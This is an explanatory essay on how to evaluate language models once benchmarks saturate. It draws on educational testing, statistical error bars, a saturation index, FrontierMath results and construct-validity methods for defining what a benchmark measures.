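# Measuring how well capable language models perform once they can do the basic tasks

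## What a test score says about a language model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The result is usually the percentage of questions a model answered correctly. Suppose two language models each answer 97 of 100 mathematics questions correctly. One explains its working clearly enough for a student to follow, covers the awkward special cases, and gives the same answers when researchers rerun the test. The other reaches its answers through cramped and partly irrelevant working, and misses three different questions on a second run. Both score 97% because the scoring rule only compares each final answer with a key, once per question. The score doesn't measure how well a model explains its answers, whether it covers special cases, or how consistent it is between runs.

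This loss mattered less when models got 40 or 60 questions right, because scores still differed a good deal between models. Near the ceiling, scores hardly differ, which researchers call saturation. Most of what a user would still like to know about two saturated models is in the information that the scoring rule discards.

### Three questions behind one number

People read a score as evidence on three separate questions: whether the model can do the task at all, how often it succeeds, and how good the result is.

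Two models with the same average score can differ in how reliably they solve each question. Suppose that on a 100-question test, model A always solves 97 questions and never solves the other three, while model B has a 97% chance of solving each question, independently at each attempt. Both average 97. If each model gets five attempts per question and a question counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, A still scores 97 and B scores practically 100. If all five attempts must succeed, A still scores 97 but B drops to about 86, since 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.859. AI researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A programmer who can test five drafts and discard the failures should prefer B, while someone who wants invoices processed unattended should prefer A.

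Real models differ in this way too. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, rewrote the questions of six benchmarks in several wordings with the same meaning and recorded how many wordings each model answered correctly. They found 118 pairs of models whose average success differed by at most two points. In about half of these pairs, the model that led on the lenient count (at least one of five wordings correct) trailed on the strict count (all five correct). Most of the reversals were small, but in 11 pairs the gap exceeded two points on both counts. The largest reversal was between two small Llama models from Meta on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the older model led by 10.0 points on the strict count and trailed by 9.3 on the lenient one. Most of the models in the study were small or answered without extended reasoning, so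 the size of these gaps may not carry over to the strongest current systems. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting the strict, average and lenient figures side by side.

The same problem arises with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of new releases had raised accuracy far more than reliability. One of their measures, consistency, is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate over repeated runs. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails the same tasks on every run therefore scores 1, because the measure is designed to separate consistency from success.

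The quality of a result depends on standards that an answer key seldom includes. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, in which automated tests decide whether a model's fix works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of such projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had adopted and accepted only 68% of them, so METR used 68% rather than 100% as the baseline for the models. Even with that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model-written fixes that passed the tests, so a pass was weak evidence that a maintainer would want the code. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. METR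 does not read this as a limit on what the models can do, because each had a single attempt with no feedback from a reviewer, and the newest of them dates from autumn 2025.

### Where AI benchmarks came from

Early benchmarks tested whether a method could do a task at all, and counting correct answers is enough to measure that. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the example of MNIST, a 1998 collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The task is to name the digit. Each answer is either right or wrong, and no correct answer is better than another. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers consider the benchmark solved.

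The practice is older than MNIST. In 1959 Bill Highleyman set out many of its principles in a doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and he posted his dataset to other researchers. It became the norm in the late 1980s through DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had funded machine translation and computer vision research that promised a lot, but had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. DARPA responded with the Common Task Framework, in which everyone worked on the same concrete problem, built systems using the same public data, and was scored on data withheld from them all. The framework was used to compare methods. If two teams train on the same data and one makes fewer errors on the withheld data, that team probably has the better method for this problem. The error rate also estimates how the system would do on fresh data, as long as the system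 has not seen the test data and there are enough test cases, drawn independently from the same source as the fresh data.

Benchmarks worked, at least for ranking models, without a theory of what they measured. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, writes that benchmarks "followed no scientific principles", and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, likewise find no clear theoretical framework behind how datasets are made. Yet models that did better on ImageNet, a large photo-classification benchmark, generally did better on other image datasets too, and the order held even on a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. The accuracy figures did not carry over. An engineer could therefore use the rankings to choose a method, even though no one had settled what an accuracy of 80% meant.

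### The vocabulary of educational testing

Educational testing was developed for human test-takers. The founding papers of its statistical theory, by Francis Edgeworth in 1888 and Charles Spearman in 1904, address what is still the central problem, which is how to use a limited number of fallible answers to learn about a quality that nobody can observe directly. The field has developed a precise vocabulary for this, and NCME, the US professional body for educational measurement, collects much of it in its *Assessment Glossary*.

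An *item* is a question or task for the test-taker, such as "Solve 3x + 5 = 20" or a request to repair a faulty program. The *construct* is the concept or characteristic that the test is meant to measure, such as algebraic reasoning in a test of equations and word problems. *Ability*, written θ, is the test-taker's level on the construct. It is an estimate and differs from the number of right answers. A model that scores 60% on a very hard algebra test may well have more ability than one that scores 90% on an easy one.

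An item's *difficulty* is the amount of ability it requires, so the equation above has low difficulty and a problem from a mathematical olympiad has high difficulty. Its *discrimination* is how sharply it separates test-takers above that level from those below it. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes discrimination as a slope, so when it is high, a small rise in ability brings a large rise in the chance of a correct answer. A problem that nearly all the stronger models solve and nearly all the weaker ones miss discriminates well. A problem with a misprint in the answer key barely discriminates, because strong and weak models alike are marked wrong. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates ability, difficulty and discrimination together from the answers.

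*Reliability* is the consistency of scores when the measurement is repeated. Statisticians express it as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. If ten models score between 50 and 90 and each score moves by a point or two on a second run, reliability is high. If all ten score between 96 and 98, the same small movements reshuffle the ranking and reliability is low. A test's reliability therefore depends on which models take it. Rabanser and colleagues, like many engineers, use "reliability" for the steadiness of the agent itself, for which "dependability" is a safer name.

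*Validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. A high algebra score may be good evidence that a model can solve equations but poor evidence that it can teach them, so strictly speaking, no test is valid in itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the relation as M ∧ A → I, where the measured scores M and certain assumptions A together yield the inference I. Inferring teaching ability from the algebra score requires the doubtful assumption that a model that solves equations well also explains them well. Adding more equations to the test would not support that assumption.

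### How a large-scale assessment is made

The most elaborate tests in this tradition are two surveys, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which reports what American pupils can do, and the OECD's PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in some eighty countries. NAEP starts with a framework that sets out the knowledge and skills to be assessed in a subject. According to *Develop the Assessment Framework*, from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a governing board writes the framework with subject experts, teachers and members of the public, and keeps it stable for as long as possible so that results from different years remain comparable. NCES then produces items to fit the framework. Its *Create the Assessment* explains that teachers and specialists review the items for bias and quality, and a national pilot shows whether pupils understand each item, how hard it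 is and how long it takes. The items are then revised and reviewed again. The whole cycle can take three years, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *How It works*. Each pupil answers only a few half-hour blocks from a much larger pool, so raw counts of correct answers are not comparable between pupils. Statisticians therefore use item response theory to place all pupils and items on one scale, a step called scaling. Linking then connects that scale with those of earlier years, and the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* estimates the error this step adds. The last step is reporting, for which the OECD divides the scale into proficiency levels. NAEP publishes no average for a group with fewer than 62 pupils, and PISA requires at least 30 students from five schools, as Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) point out in *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*.

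### Why AI researchers turned to educational testing

Comparing language models on a benchmark no longer isolates the effect of the method, because companies train them on different huge collections of internet text. Outsiders also cannot tell what text a model was trained on before the test, and Hardt compares this to ranking students without knowing who crammed for the exam. Because one model can attempt almost any task, readers also began to treat benchmark scores as measures of broad qualities such as reasoning. These qualities are constructs, and the old benchmark practice had no means of supporting claims about them.

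Truong and Koyejo distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury in a thermometer becomes a measurement of temperature only once somebody understands how mercury expands with heat. A two-point difference on MMLU is so far closer to the height alone, because nobody has shown whether the test measures one quality or several, whether other questions from the same subjects would produce the same ranking, or how much of the difference is noise. Psychologists and test developers have been working on these problems for a century.

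Researchers also had more practical reasons to borrow methods from testing. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, contain errors, and that one model rose from third-lowest to second place when researchers used statistical checks from testing to find and remove them. The paper also cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, of which roughly 22% did not define what they measured. To reduce costs, researchers have also chosen items to suit each model, as computerised exams do for each candidate, and recovered scores to within 2% from between 1 and 18% of the items.

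Methods from human testing can be applied to language models because both fields collect the same kind of data. Test-takers answer items, their answers fill a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item, and the analyst infers ability from the pattern. The Stanford AIMS Lab finds that the standard models of item response theory fit benchmark data well. It attributes this to the form of the data, which consists of right and wrong answers to items of varying difficulty, rather than to any resemblance between machines and people.

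The differences are more numerous:

- Constructs such as verbal reasoning have decades of theory behind them for people, while researchers still dispute what "reasoning" means in a model.
- A model may have met the test items, or their answers, in its training data (contamination).
- Much of the work people want from models is open-ended, with no answer key.
- When an agent works for hours in a changing environment, it is unclear where one item stops and the next begins.
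- The test-taker is often a model together with the software around it, and both affect the score.
- Developers may update a model within weeks, so an estimate of its ability goes out of date quickly.
- An item may be harder for a model than for a person of equal overall ability, which would break what test developers call measurement invariance.
- An evaluator can give a model the same item a thousand times with its memory cleared, which no examiner can do with a pupil.

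## Deciding whether a benchmark still separates models

Before building a new test, an evaluator should check whether the old one still separates models. A benchmark separates two models when the gap between their scores is larger than chance would plausibly produce. Such a gap is harder to achieve when scores are near the maximum.

### Telling a real gap from noise

On a 500-item benchmark, a model that solves 97% of the items (485) may not be better than one that solves 96% (480). The items are only a sample of the questions the test's writers could have asked, and a different 500 would have given slightly different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a model that solves a share s of n independent items, it is √(s(1 − s)/n), or 0.76 points for the first model and 0.88 for the second. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the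 sum of their squares, about 1.16 points, so the one-point gap is only 0.86 standard errors. Researchers conventionally require 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two equally good models only one time in twenty. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a one-point gap would need about 2,600 items to reach 1.96.

Both models answered the same items, but this calculation treats their scores as if they came from different tests. Items that both models solved or both missed don't help show which model is better. Suppose the first model alone solved 10 items, the second alone solved 5, both solved 475, and neither solved the other 10. If the models were equally good, each of the 15 items that only one model solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either, and the standard error of the difference between the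 two counts would be √15, or about 3.9 items. The observed difference is 5 items, which is 5/√15 ≈ 1.29 standard errors.

The ratio rises from 0.86 to 1.29 because the models tend to fail on the same items. If their failures were unrelated, there would be about 34 items that only one model fails, and the ratio would stay at 0.86. With the overlap in the example, about 1,150 items would be enough instead of 2,600.

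A ratio of 1.29 is still weak evidence, because fifteen tosses of a fair coin split 10–5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time. Near the ceiling, calculating this probability directly is safer, because the ratio becomes unreliable when few items are in dispute. If there were only five disputed items and the first model won them all, the ratio would be 2.24, which looks convincing, but five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in sixteen.

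Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models by their question-level differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that one error bar per model generally won't work for every comparison on a leaderboard. The standard error of a difference depends on how much the two models' failures overlap, which varies from pair to pair.

### Noise that the simple formula misses

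Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve an item on one run and miss it on the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Even equal scores can hide this variation. The research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems, once in the web app and once in its own software. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that each run solved six problems, but only four were the same. Averaging several answers to each item removes much of this noise. Wang found that combining averaging with pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

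The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If ten questions concern the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may miss all ten, so they give less information than ten separate questions would. Statisticians correct for this with clustered standard errors, which treat related answers as a group. *evalci* cites evidence that these can be more than three times as large as standard errors that assume independence. With a threefold increase, 500 items would give about as much information as 55 independent ones. Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

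A developer can also introduce bias by choosing which score to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a model released in September 2026, gives each model's highest score across effort levels. Because scores are noisy, the highest of several tends to overstate a model's ability.

### An index of saturation

Paired comparison needs each model's answer to each item, but leaderboards often publish only totals. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces an index that works from the totals. The paper defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the test allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but far below that level, the benchmark has stagnated. Five models bunched at 30% might share a weakness that a new kind of model will overcome, or the scoring might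 be too noisy to show the differences between them. The definition does not use human performance, because models can exceed it and still differ from one another.

The index takes five steps:

1. Take the scores of the five best models, s₁ (highest) to s₅.
2. Replace the number of items n with a smaller effective sample size, n^α. The default is α = 0.5, the square root, so 500 items count as about 22.
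3. Compute the standard error of the difference between the first and fifth scores: SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^α).
4. Divide the range of the scores by it to get the normalised range: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
5. Compute the index as exp(−R²). It is 1 when the five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out.

Akhtar and colleagues sort the results into five bins by index: very high saturation (0.9 or more), high (0.7 to 0.9), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), low (0.01 to 0.3) and very low (below 0.01). They shrink the sample size because the benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. If they used the true number of items, the largest benchmarks would have almost no standard error and would rarely count as saturated.

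The index depends heavily on the choice of α. Suppose the first- and fifth-ranked models score 97% and 96% on 500 items. With the default α, the standard error is 5.5 points, R is 0.18 and the index is about 0.97, which indicates very high saturation. With α = 1, the standard error is the usual 1.16 points, R is 0.86 and the index is about 0.48, which indicates only moderate saturation.

The paper's sensitivity analysis shows the same problem across the whole collection. When Akhtar and colleagues raised α from 0.5 to 1, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means an identical order), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same bin. With α = 0 the figure was 23.3%, and with the top three models instead of the top five it was 48.3%. Most benchmarks that changed bins moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore useful for ranking benchmarks from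 more to less saturated, but a poor basis for declaring any one of them saturated. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), by other researchers, has already applied the default version to seven further benchmarks of writing.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, mainly from AI companies' reports on new models. They found that 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Setting α to 1 would lower the index of every benchmark, so the count of 29 is less certain than the finding that saturation is common.

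Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated: 54.5% of those more than five years old were, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years. This trend alone was too weak to rule out chance, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers put all the properties into one statistical model. Popularity, measured by citations, had no clear effect once they accounted for age.

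Larger tests were less saturated, but partly because the index depends on the number of items. If two tests have the same first and fifth scores, the one with more items has a smaller standard error and so a lower index. More items separate models better, as the worked example showed, but the study is weak evidence that size delays saturation in any other way.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. One of the paper's examples is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids, which was still unsaturated at the time. Scores on the first version of ARC-AGI have since converged, with all five models scored in OpenAI's results between 97.5% and 98.5%. Expert curation may delay saturation, but it has not prevented it.

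The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test sets, and concludes that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The comparison between multiple-choice and open-ended benchmarks had 28 in one group and 31 in the other, so the lack of a difference there is better evidence that changing the format won't keep a test useful for longer.

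### FrontierMath's fourteen months

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when older mathematics benchmarks no longer separated the leading models. Those models solved less than 2% of it. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each turning several weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). A few days later, Wolf (2025) reported 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private, in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Epoch suggested on its website that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

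GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, one problem ahead of its nearest rival, a lead Epoch AI described as not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% (± 6 points) in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (40 of 41 private problems) and solved the last remaining problem that every earlier model had failed.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, but this access does not explain the rise to 38%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch had withheld. The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. Faulty problems had probably limited the highest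 possible score on the original version, but these changes are far too small to account for a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

With 41 problems, even a large lead is uncertain. In OpenAI's results, Astra solved 40 and the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 36 (87.8%). The evidence for Astra is strongest if it solved every problem Claude Fable 5.1 did, plus four more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, one of them would win all four by chance one time in eight.

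Applying the saturation index to these scores shows what the index leaves out. The table adds GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath Erdős, which has 68 research mathematics problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models, of which GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four solved none.

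| Benchmark | First and fifth scores | Index with α = 0.5 | Index with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% and 93.7% | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% and 73.2% | 0.18 | below 0.001 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 2.9% and 0% | 0.78 | 0.13 |

With the default α, Tier 4 has low saturation, although Epoch had declared it saturated. Both can be right, because Tier 4 can hardly show whether a future model is better than Astra but still separates Astra from Claude Opus 5, the fifth model. FrontierMath Erdős has high saturation even though the best model failed on 66 of its 68 problems, because Akhtar and colleagues' formula uses the best observed score instead of the ceiling. Anyone who uses the index should therefore also check the raw scores. A high index indicates saturation when scores are around 97%, but stagnation when they are around 3%.

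### When saturation means that a task is solved

Akhtar and colleagues accept saturation as a sign of mastery if the benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined capability. The evaluator still has to rule out that the models have learned only this particular test, for example by writing new items to the same specification and checking whether the models score as well on them.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Because the older vulnerabilities might have appeared in models' training data, OpenAI built another version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. The newer items may also be harder, so the drop may not be due to memorisation alone. Either way, the perfect score did not mean that Astra could exploit every known vulnerability.

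The near-perfect score on Tier 4 is likewise evidence about hard problems with a known, checkable answer. It does not extend to research mathematics in general, since the same model solved only 3% of FrontierMath Erdős, where it had to produce complete proofs on a budget of $300 per problem. A correct final answer also does not show how the model found it. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, told 量子位 that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

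### What to do with a saturated test

The easiest choice is to retire a benchmark that no longer separates models. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to set the conditions for retirement or revision in advance. Based on the arithmetic above, a workable condition is to decide on the smallest difference that would matter to a user and stop ranking models by the test once it has too few items to detect that difference. A retired test may still separate smaller and cheaper models, and it can show that an update has made a strong model worse.

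If the leading models still need ranking, harder items usually help more than additional items of the same kind. Suppose one model solves 97% of items and a second solves 96%. Their odds of solving an item are about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, a ratio of about 1.35. If that ratio also held on items that the second model solves half the time, the first would solve about 57% of them, and 350 items would be enough to establish the difference instead of 2,600. Item response theory describes this effect as a loss of information about ability near the ceiling.

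Items can also be too hard. On FrontierMath Erdős, Astra solved two more problems than each of the other four models, which tied. Astra's single run cost roughly $20,000. Models must also write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, which adds a second task to the mathematics. Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean. A model could therefore find a solution but fail the item because it couldn't write the proof in Lean.

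Another drawback of unsolved problems is that people and models keep solving them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Later models may be trained on those solutions. Epoch's remedy is to exclude any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest, so the test shrinks as more problems are excluded.

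The remaining option is to get more information from each answer, and stricter scoring may be enough to do this. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2% of tasks within four attempts but 88.0% with one. The single-attempt score therefore leaves more room for a better model to show improvement. Graders can also judge the quality of the work, or read the transcripts for details missing from the final answers.

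First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, takes this approach. In October 2026, thirty experts met for two days to grade five AI systems' anonymised solutions to ten problems. For each problem, at least one system found a correct solution. The best system was ProofCouncil, software that runs on top of GPT-6 Astra. It solved nine problems, and Astra alone solved seven. The top scores for correctness were therefore close to the maximum. The experts also graded how well each solution was written and whether it credited earlier work, and these grades left much more room for improvement. They judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and four of Astra's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for their writing.

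## Defining the quality to be measured

Before the First Proof experts could grade writing and citations, someone had to decide that both are part of a good proof. Anyone evaluating open-ended work has to make a similar decision, because a grader can't tell what to look for from a phrase such as "writes well" or "reasons well". Educational testing has a method for defining such qualities in terms of what a grader can observe.

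### From a construct to a task

The starting point is an assessment framework like NAEP's. A reading test might use the Common European Framework of Reference, which describes what a language learner can do at each of six levels. A description of a skill is not yet a test question, however. Evidence-centred design, which Robert Mislevy and colleagues set out in 2003, fills the gap by having designers settle three things in order:

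- **Claim:** what they want to conclude about the test-taker.
- **Evidence:** what they would need to see in the test-taker's work to believe the claim.
- **Task:** what situation would produce such work.

Suppose a law firm wants to know whether a model "writes good legal summaries". A claim precise enough to test would be that, given an appeal judgment it has not seen before, the model writes a summary of about 300 words that a lawyer can rely on when deciding whether the ruling affects a client. The claim specifies the document, the length and the reader. A summary for the client would need other qualities. The claim has at least four components:

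| Component | Evidence | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Every statement matches a passage in the judgment | A judgment that sets out the losing side's argument at length, so that a careless reader could mistake it for the court's view |
| Coverage | The summary gives the legal question, the decision, the main reasons and the court's order | A judgment whose decisive point takes up one paragraph in the middle |
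| Legal precision | The summary keeps conditions and exceptions, and separates the ruling from the judge's passing remarks | A ruling that applies only to contracts signed after a certain date |
| Usefulness | A lawyer who has read only the summary correctly says which clients the ruling affects | Short descriptions of several clients, some affected and some not |

Usefulness costs the most to test because it takes lawyers' time, but it is the closest to what the firm cares about. The components can also conflict, since a summary that keeps every exception is more precise but may be harder to use. Graders should score each component separately, because a single overall grade would hide this trade-off.

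The designers must also decide what should not affect the score. A longer summary has room for more points, and graders may mistake length for thoroughness, so every model should have the same word limit. A model may also have been trained on a famous judgment and articles about it, and could then summarise the case well without using the document. The designers can avoid this problem by using unpublished judgments, or detect it by changing a detail, such as the sum awarded, and checking which figure appears in the summary. Formatting needs similar care, because if the firm's software rejects a summary over a missing heading, that doesn't show how well the model understands the law.

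### The argument from score to decision

The psychologist Samuel Messick described two general ways in which a test can miss its construct. It can leave out part of the construct, as a summary test would if it checked only faithfulness. It can also let something irrelevant affect the scores, such as length. Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned validity into a practical procedure. The evaluator writes out the argument that leads from the score to a decision, and then looks for evidence on each step. For the law firm, the argument has four steps:

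1. **Scoring:** the grades reflect the quality of the summaries. This fails if graders reward length.
2. **Generalisation:** the model would get a similar average on other judgments of the same kind. This is doubtful if all the test judgments come from one court.
3. **Extrapolation:** good summaries in the test predict good summaries at work. This may fail if the firm's real files are badly scanned or full of irrelevant papers.
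4. **Decision:** the firm should use the model. This fails if one missed exception costs more than the summaries save.

Evidence for one step does not support the others. For example, hiring more graders makes the scoring more trustworthy but does not show that the test resembles the firm's work.

The last step in Freiesleben and Zezulka's framework for benchmarks is to narrow the claim to what the evidence supports. If the firm tested only commercial appeals, it should make no claim about criminal ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka also show that conclusions from low scores require as much justification as conclusions from high ones. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict events in young people's lives, and every model did poorly. Some concluded that life events are unpredictable, which follows only if they can rule out other explanations, such as too small a sample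 or important facts missing from the data.

Software can now do some of this work. Von Davier (2026), in *The Computational Assessment Stack*, proposes storing the construct as a network of skills that a computer can search. A program could find skills that no item tests and reject items that don't meet the specification. Von Davier stresses that these checks provide no evidence of validity. An item can match the specification even if the specification describes the wrong skills.

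### What benchmark papers define

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often the makers of language-model benchmarks take these steps. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

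Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term (for example, "harmlessness") has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 41% of all the papers therefore used a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522).

Just over half of the reviewed papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid. The reviewers accepted weak evidence, and some of these papers did little more than suggest that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% of the reviewed papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

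These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show what a better definition would involve. Its makers describe the problems as a test of informal reasoning and say they are difficult because they combine reading comprehension with logic. A wrong answer could come from a mistake in either, or in arithmetic. Bean and colleagues recommend rating how much of each skill every problem requires. They would also let models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5, which the scoring software would work out, so that arithmetic mistakes no longer count as failures of reasoning. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a measure of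 school mathematics, but less clearly so as a measure of logical reasoning.

### Checking a definition against the data

A definition of the quality being measured can be tested statistically. If a benchmark measures a single ability, one number per model should predict its answers about as well as two numbers would. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested this with the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They used the benchmark's own division into STEM subjects (3,153 questions on science, technology and mathematics) and all others (10,889), and estimated each model's ability on each group separately with item response theory.

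The two abilities correlated at 0.965, where 1 would make them indistinguishable. Using two abilities predicted withheld answers slightly better than using one. The improvement was too consistent to be chance, but across roughly 700,000 withheld answers, it raised the probability assigned to each actual answer by an average of only about 0.035% of its value. The total score is therefore a fair summary of both groups for most models. The exceptions include models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which did better on STEM than their other results suggested.

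Paquin and Jain also examined what makes a question hard. They computed nine features of each question's wording, including the length of the chain of reasoning and the share of words that name particular people, places or things. Together, these features explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. STEM questions with a larger share of such words tended to be harder, but that share made practically no difference in the other groups. This contrast between the groups was clear even under the strictest test.

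From these results Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures factual recall rather than reasoning, but the data do not support a conclusion this strong. STEM is a poor stand-in for reasoning because College Biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, while Formal Logic does not count as STEM. Paquin and Jain also warn that 22% of the top 50 models by total score drop out of the top 50 on STEM questions. But randomly selecting the same number of questions would displace about 14%, and selecting whole subjects would displace about 22%. They accept that the figure is a problem for users of the leaderboard and not separate evidence of two abilities.

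Other checks compare different tests. Two mathematics benchmarks should rank models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should also agree with each other more than with a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. If they don't, the scores provide no evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied this reasoning to 4,395 open-weight models and 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm.

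Scores on nearly all the tasks rose together, with an average correlation of 0.64. Kearns used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden qualities that could explain such correlations, and found one factor behind 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. This factor may not be general intelligence, because the number of parameters in a model, a measure of its size, accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on it. Task scores could be correlated because they increase with model size, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age.

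Kearns then changed the analysis in two ways, by including model size and by letting scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line as ability rises. Three factors replaced the single large one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns interprets them as simple counting and parsing, a feel for meaning (as in sarcasm), and keeping track of several steps. Kearns attributes the loss of the dominant factor to including size, but the version with the curve and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve was probably the main cause. The revised analysis also predicted results on left-out tasks with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

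Statistical checks can give evidence against a definition, for example by showing that a supposedly single ability behaves like two. They cannot determine how many abilities there are, because the answer depends on the assumptions of the analysis, and they do not name those abilities.

### The missing theory of ability

In education, curricula and theories of learning guide these choices. A test of fractions draws on a curriculum that sets out what pupils learn and in what order, and on research into the mistakes they make. A pupil who answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 has added the numerators and denominators separately, and a teacher will recognise the misunderstanding. Language models follow no such curriculum, and no accepted theory specifies which abilities they have or which depend on others. Researchers also disagree about whether human abilities are the right categories for models.

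In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that evaluators should state their theory of capability openly, since every score assumes one. Reporting the percentage of correct answers treats capability as average performance and every item as equally informative. Item response theory treats capability as a hidden level that affects performance more on some items than on others. Cognitive diagnostic models replace the single level with a list of skills and specify which skills each item requires. Bayesian networks add links between skills, so that weakness in one can explain weakness in another.

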